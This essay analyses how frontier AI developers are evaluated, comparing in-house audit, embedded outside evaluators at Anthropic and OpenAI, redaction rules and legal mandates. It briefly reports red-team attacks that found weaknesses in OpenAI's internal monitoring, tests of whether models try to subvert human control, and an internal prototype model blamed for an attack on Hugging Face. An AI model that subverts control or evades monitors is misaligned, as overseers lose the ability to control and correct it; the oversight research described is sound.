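Some critics worry more about a shared ideology than about individual conflicts of interest. Many people in AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its supporters think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Curi reports that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have drawn criticism for close ties to the movement and to the companies they would police.

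Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluation organisations, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that checked those companies. He also applies METR's own test of whether fully disclosing a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". He grants that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees may have sold theirs, but he argues that this isn't enough, because independence is partly about whether the public can believe in it.

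These criticisms imply different errors. Evaluators who fear extinction might exaggerate the danger, while those who regard Anthropic's staff as friends and allies might judge Anthropic too leniently, which is closer to Gyges' complaint. Both could happen, perhaps in different reports, but critics should say which they expect so that others can check the prediction against what evaluators publish.

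METR has both agreed with Anthropic and criticised it, although it depends on the company for access. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. These reviews do not show whether a less dependent evaluator would have been harsher.

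A shared outlook can also affect which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks at frontier companies and neglect everyday harms, such as those from AI that screens job applicants. An evaluator who reports honestly on biological weapons could still never examine hiring. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to state their value judgments openly and record the evidence for each finding. They also think evaluators should not decide which risks deserve regulation. They admit that measuring an ideological conflict of interest needs more research.

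It would help to have evaluators with different backgrounds and funding sources. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI for its clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These evaluators would be less likely to share METR's assumptions, but a contractor has customers to please and a rival may want to make its competitor look bad. The public has more reason to believe a finding if two evaluators with opposite biases agree on it than if two with the same bias do.

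### How independent can an in-house team be?

One study of credit ratings suggests that a company can give its own employees some useful independence. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same agency. A business-oriented team rated collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that lost much of their value in the 2008 crisis, and a surveillance team monitored them afterwards. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The teams' different roles within the agency may have affected their accuracy. But investors who relied on the business team's ratings got little benefit from the surveillance team's better judgment.

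Many large companies try to create a similar separation through internal audit, in which employees or hired specialists check how the company manages its risks. The auditors report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Professional standards give the board a role in appointing and removing the head of internal audit, so a manager cannot easily replace that person for reporting a problem.

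*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what an internal audit team could examine at an AI developer. Audits of a model go out of date quickly, need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer and rely more on ordinary security skills. Audits of governance, such as who has the power to stop a release, are the cheapest and change least. As of late 2025, the paper found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' company-wide controls. This work is specific to each company and therefore expensive for outsiders, so internal audit could fill much of the gap.

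The team can include people who aren't employees. Gomez and colleagues compare in-house teams, fully outsourced teams, and mixed teams in which an employee leads outside specialists. In-house work reduces the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence. The researchers see advantages in the mixed model because the company can restrict its most sensitive information to a few people and still bring in outside judgment.

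Reporting to the board protects a team from managers, but not from the board. Directors who want an early release may ignore the auditors. Gomez and colleagues mention that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI audits in government agencies, calls internal audit necessary but not sufficient, partly because auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

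Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not. METR reviewed two sections of that report, but under terms it had agreed with Anthropic. A review requested by the trust, rather than by the company's managers, would have cost Anthropic little and made the result more credible.

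In-house evaluators also need protection if they disagree with their managers. They may worry more about losing their jobs than about a fall in the share price. Suppose an evaluator owns shares worth $2 million and would lose another $1 million in shares if dismissed. If a critical report delays a release and lowers the share price by 1%, the evaluator loses $20,000 on the shares they own. If the report also creates a 5% chance of dismissal, that adds an expected loss of $50,000, not counting salary. A developer could reduce both pressures by paying its evaluators the same total in cash instead of shares and requiring the board's consent to dismiss them.

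Employees must also be protected after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. A 2025 California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such risks.

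People outside the company still can't see whether employees feel free to object. An outside evaluator could help by reading the internal reviewers' original reports and interviewing them without their managers present. If the reviewers had recommended against a release and the company went ahead, the evaluator could tell the public about the disagreement, which the developer's own report might leave out.

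## Evaluators who work inside the developer

An outsider who wants to read internal reviewers' reports, or talk to the reviewers without their managers present, usually has to work inside the company for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this in 2026. Williamson's theory allows for this arrangement, because he did not think a firm had to choose between buying from strangers and using its own employees.

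### Between a contract and a job

In *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991), Williamson described hybrid governance, in which two parties stay legally separate but tie themselves closely together, as in franchises and long-term supply contracts. The owner of a franchised restaurant keeps the profits but has to follow the chain's recipes and admit its inspectors.

Williamson compared how well each arrangement copes with change. Separate firms are good at adjustments each can make alone, because each keeps what it saves. A single firm is better at adjustments several people must make together, because a manager can order them. A hybrid is moderately good at both. Courts enforce contracts between firms but usually refuse to settle disputes between departments of one firm, so its managers decide them.

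METR's embedded evaluators remain employed by METR and keep their right to disagree while they work with the developer's staff and systems under the developer's security rules.

Williamson expected hybrids to be cheapest when asset specificity is moderate. Suppose k is the share of an evaluation that is useful to only one developer, and the cost of managing the work is 1 + 10k under an ordinary contract, 3 + 5k with an embedded evaluator and 6 + k in-house. These numbers are invented, but they follow his assumption that closer arrangements cost more to set up and that their costs rise more slowly with specificity.

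| Share specific to one developer | Ordinary contract | Embedded evaluator | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

An embedded evaluator is the cheapest option when k is between 0.4 and 0.75. Tests of internal monitoring probably have a higher k, so a developer that only wants to find faults should still run them in-house. If the developer also wants an outside check, embedding the evaluator makes it much cheaper for the tests that are hardest to contract out. At k = 0.9, an outside check under an ordinary contract costs 3.1 units more than in-house work, while one by an embedded evaluator costs only 0.6 more.

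When circumstances change, the parties to a hybrid have to agree on what to do, whereas a manager can give a new order and a buyer in an ordinary market can switch sellers. Williamson therefore thought that frequent surprises would hurt hybrids most, which matters in a fast-moving industry like AI. An embedded evaluator who needs something new, for example, has to ask the developer for it.

Williamson also had in mind two parties who both want the deal to work. The public is a third party to an evaluation and may be worse off if the evaluator and developer get along too well.

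### What testing from outside misses

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger a model poses also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which such a test doesn't cover.

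In a paper on embedded assessments from the research group GovAI, Charnock and colleagues describe further practical advantages. A developer can better protect sensitive systems when evaluators use them in the developer's offices. An evaluator who sees something odd can ask a nearby employee about it. And if there is an incident, the access agreement is already in place and the evaluator knows the systems.

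Embedded evaluators also take up the developer's staff time, and they can find embarrassing or unlawful conduct that a court might later force them to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting these problems with standard contracts, a company liaison and agreed procedures for legal demands.

### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood on or before July 21, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates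 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots with four organisations. The table includes METR's earlier study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, which was nearly over when Anthropic announced the new access.

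| Arrangement | Team and length | Subject | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | METR's report, after Anthropic's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | A METR team, as an ongoing arrangement | Risks from Anthropic's models | "Employee-like" access | METR's risk assessments |
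| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI's redaction requests |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run, with a second assessment planned | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Under OpenAI's publication protocol |
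| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own software | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

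The four pilots at OpenAI serve different purposes. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. Both pilots test whether OpenAI's safety case holds up. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models.

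Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could be very useful for repair, but readers should not treat it as the same kind of evidence as an assessment that METR designed for the public.

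### The terms at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic.

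Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may then tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research may similarly explain the limits on its work, a permission that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights.

These rights partly make up for the weakness that Williamson saw in hybrids. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but an unreasonable refusal could damage its reputation. That damage depends on whether people read the report and care, so the risk will probably do more to deter refusals that are easy to explain, such as refusing to show evaluators the alarms, than refusals involving an obscure dataset.

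Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the organisation that governs OpenAI. In this respect, Transluce is more like an internal auditor than a supplier who can go to an outside arbitrator.

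Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results related to internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one such model.

This second restriction is serious because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such prototype, it could not publish the result. It would still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which could demand repairs, so the restriction makes it harder to assure the public than to get problems fixed.

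The restriction resembles the terms in contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025. Under those terms, an assessor's work with an unreleased model was confidential, and the assessor needed OpenAI's written approval before any publication. The assessor's results stopped counting as confidential once OpenAI released the model, so results from a model kept for internal use would stay confidential.

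Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said the team ignores a certain alarm, for example, Apollo could look for proof in the monitoring records. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

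The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or one employee's mistake. But a request for confirmation might reveal who spoke to Apollo, and an employee who expects this may say nothing.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. Software researchers commonly agree to such a delay so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes sense for a weakness in a monitor, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy, because publishing such a finding does not help an attacker.

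### How close is this to an employee's access?

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argues that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

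NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

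OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

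A pilot is a sensible way to discover which permissions cause trouble, and few companies would let outsiders read all their internal messages at the start. But some of the limits reduce what the evaluators can discover. A team that can read only the transcripts and tests OpenAI selects can judge those tests well and still miss an incident elsewhere. An employee's most useful remark may be about something the evaluator did not know to ask about.

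Contact with employees was already a sensitive subject before the pilots began, because OpenAI had dismissed researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of self-policing.

If employees decide on their own what an outside evaluator may see, the developer cannot protect its customers or its model weights, and it may become less willing to admit outsiders at all. But an evaluator needs employees to mention what their managers left out. If staff cannot tell which disclosures could get them fired, the cautious ones will keep quiet even when they have permission to speak.

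Clearer rules would help with both problems. A developer could state in advance that employees may discuss anything within the scope of an assessment with the embedded evaluator, and that it will not punish them for doing so in good faith. It could still forbid them from sending documents to the evaluator's private systems. The evaluator would protect the information, as it has already agreed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

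METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. Anthropic provided measurements of its training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

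METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

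Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that ability jumped once and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The scores of internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, and no outside evaluator could have produced those scores by testing the models Anthropic sells.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's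 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement sounded more definite than the private one, though it was not false. A factor of two also matters in Anthropic's risk policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, judged from the public version that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

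Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore check some of the evidence for the first half of Anthropic's threshold but have to trust METR on the second half.

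Anthropic also used its control over access to drop a planned check midway through the study. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but because it held the residual control right, METR could report that the check had been dropped but could not carry it out.

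### Is the right to mention redactions enough?

The terms had improved since METR's previous review. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely, and they expected later work to have different terms. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing their content.

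This right is valuable because it prevents a developer from making a heavily edited report look complete. But knowing that a redaction exists may not tell a reader much. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a reassuring report rests on weak evidence. Suppose also that the developer redacts weak evidence 80% of the time, and strong evidence 50% of the time because it contains trade secrets.

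- When readers learn of a redaction, the chance of weak evidence rises from 20% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.40), or about 29%.
- If the developer could redact only a few kinds of information, and so removed strong evidence just 10% of the time, the same news would raise the chance to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%.

Readers can learn more from knowing that a developer redacted something when it may redact only on narrow grounds. A right to disclose redactions therefore works best with a strict limit on what the developer may remove.

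It also matters how much of the evaluator's reasoning depends on judgment. Investors can use an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants follow detailed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies do not make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot find errors in their methods or develop better ones.

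Anthropic said its redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a report on how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same and so worsen the danger METR was studying. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. Anthropic also let METR publish an alarming conclusion, so it evidently did not use redactions to hide bad news.

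The evidence can be checked without being published. A second evaluator with different funding could read the full version and say whether it agrees. The developer's board could receive the full version, as OpenAI's committee will from Transluce. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the whole report. A second evaluator would probably improve accuracy the most, because directors and legislators seldom have the expertise to find a mistake in such an analysis.

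The developer could also agree to an expiry date for each redaction. Details of a training method may be valuable for only a year, and publishing them after that would let outsiders see whether METR had interpreted them well. This would come too late for decisions about the current model, but it would help the public decide how much to trust the next report.

METR admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that an evaluator who had been discussing a job with Anthropic declined the offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the evaluator's work. Readers can take the job offer into account, but they will find it much harder to tell whether METR softened its wording because it worried about losing access.

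### Proposed minimum terms

On September 18, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a letter on what embedded evaluation should involve. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control. They are not owned or governed by a developer, have no other significant business with it and take no payment that depends on their findings.
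- **Different viewpoints:** Each developer admits several organisations and lets them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence and speak freely to the board. The developer can first ask for redactions, but only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation:** A developer cannot punish an evaluator for an unflattering result, and the evaluator's funding does not depend on pleasing it.
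- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's pilots meet the second condition fairly well, because four organisations are studying different subjects. By Transluce's own description, its pilot does not meet the last condition. The bar on results from internal-only models is also hard to reconcile with the third. It is unclear whether Anthropic's choice of Accenture meets the first, because the two companies have also had a large commercial partnership since 2025.

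The Forum's conditions might not have changed METR's November report much, because Anthropic could have argued that the evidence it removed was critical intellectual property or that publishing it would endanger the public. But the conditions would have set a time limit on the redaction process.

Charnock and colleagues make more detailed recommendations. They want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on them and the models' alignment. A developer would have to grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell the evaluator. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents.

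They would also make a named senior employee accountable for responding to the report, and require the company to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, and to a government body if the board failed to deal with them. These duties address a weakness in the pilots, since a company can give an evaluator excellent access and still ignore its advice.

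Continuous assessment suits a company whose systems change every week. Evaluators on a six-week pilot can find a fault but cannot establish whether the repair lasted. But evaluators who stay for years will make friends with the people they assess and may begin to see problems the way those people do.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Charnock and colleagues point to banking and nuclear power as industries where inspectors already work on site. Both have long had inspectors who spend years at one company, and both have had failures that look at first like capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of the companies they inspect.

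After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor of finance, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews, described staff who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. One person said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders saw a problem, although people explaining a disaster afterwards may exaggerate what they noticed at the time.

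Being close to a company can give evaluators information without making them act on it, as happened at Wells Fargo. Employees there, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own work in 2017. It found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales practices, but found no sign that they had investigated the cause.

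The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and moves them to another site after some years. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The problem seems to have been a lack of expertise and poor communication more than divided loyalty.

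Such cases cannot show whether inspectors at a distance would have done better, and they leave out the disasters that resident inspectors prevented. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) offers a more useful comparison. After an American bank regulator closed some of its local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same county. This suggests that the nearby supervisors had not mainly been captured by the banks, since losing captured supervisors should have done little harm.

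The supervisors in that study worked near the banks, but not necessarily inside them, so the result supports local knowledge more directly than it supports embedding. They were also public officials with legal powers, and a bank cannot end its supervision because it dislikes a report. Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators voluntarily, so an AI evaluator has a reason for leniency that a bank examiner lacks, even if both are equally friendly with their hosts.

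Leniency can also come from an inspector's priorities. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared state and federal supervisors who were required to take turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. State supervisors appeared to be more worried about the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the theory that they hoped for jobs at the banks.

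Developers could have two organisations take turns examining the same monitoring system. A lasting difference between their judgments would show that at least one of them was too strict or too lenient. Some evaluators could also stay outside the company and read the embedded team's full notes. They would know less about the systems, but they might ask why nobody had followed up a warning that insiders had grown used to.

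## Where law requires outside evaluation

A developer that voluntarily admits embedded evaluators can also stop. Legislators can remove that choice by requiring outside evaluation. They have an economic reason to do so, because people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from a missed flaw.

### Why a developer may choose too little outside testing

Suppose an independent evaluator costs a developer 5 units more than in-house testing and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, of which the developer would bear 200 through damages and lost business.

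- The evaluator saves everyone together 10 units on average, so hiring one is worth a net 5 units.
- It saves the developer only 2 units, so the developer tests in-house.
- The developer would hire the evaluator voluntarily only if it bore at least half of the harm.

The problem is worse when a favourable report would bring in business. If such a report would bring in 10 units, and a strict evaluator is 30 percentage points less likely to write one, choosing the strict evaluator costs the developer another 3 units on average.

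Courts could reduce the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the victims of an engineered disease might never prove which model helped its makers. Kalkar and colleagues cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that companies doing something risky know more about the danger than anyone else, yet may invest too little in understanding or reducing it.

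Requiring an evaluation that costs 5 units would be wasteful if it lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points, which would save 3 units on average. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want legislators to base the requirement on how severe and reversible the possible harm is. The same model might need an independent evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails.

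A developer that doesn't want an evaluation will look for the cheapest one that satisfies the law, so the law's exact terms matter a great deal.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Legal status | Outside evaluation required | What a developer can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Independent tests of the model | Tests of a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or for which no qualified evaluator can be found |
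| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | Outside tests of the model itself |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | None | All outside evaluation, if it discloses this |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge from September 2026 | An external auditor of internal controls | Any legal penalty for breaking the pledge |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but lets them use their own staff. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

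Under Appendix 3.5, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to or safer than a suitable reference model for the risk in question. They are also exempt if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

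Without this last exemption, a shortage of evaluators could block a release. But the developer runs the search and sets the terms. If it offers only a few days of black-box access, it may attract nobody, because few evaluators would prepare for so little access.

Illinois went further than any other American state when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law's audit requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

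The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with several problems that voluntary evaluators face. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents, but can make the auditor read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

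However, the auditor does not have to test a model. The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in another part of the law. A framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment, so a developer could still do nearly all its testing in-house.

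The audit could still uncover something important because it also covers the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor with the unredacted documents could compare what a developer tells the public with what it says internally, as METR did with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up the company's research. The developer cannot end the auditor's access over a question it dislikes, but it chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. The audit provisions entitle state officials only to a redacted copy of the report, so the officials may be unable to check the auditor's reasoning.

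California's SB 53 uses much of the same language but doesn't require an audit. A developer must say in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved, and one that used none complies by saying so. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either. The legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

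The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a pledge with no legal force of its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the findings. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it allows for turning these steps into law later.

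In December the companies accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

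The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. This could be useful if the companies let them criticise the drafts. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract for a narrow review.

### Government testers

Testing by a government institute is separate from both in-house and contracted evaluation, because the developer neither employs nor pays the testers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models under agreements with developers. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, says the center has completed more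 than 40 evaluations.

A publicly funded institute does not need a developer's fees or a donor's approval, and it can pay for tests that would benefit the public but that no developer would buy. However, its budget and leadership depend on politicians. Transformer mentions a report that the Commerce Department had selected a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to run CAISI, then reversed its decision during his onboarding. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing private evaluators might work better outside government, partly to avoid political changes and salary limits.

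Testers with security clearances can use secret knowledge about weapons or hostile states' hacking methods. Few developers could judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design was correct, and officials could not lawfully tell staff without clearance. But the results may have to stay secret too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it would not publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before their release. The public cannot tell what a good result means without knowing the criteria, so clearance does more to improve the government's decisions than to reassure anyone else.

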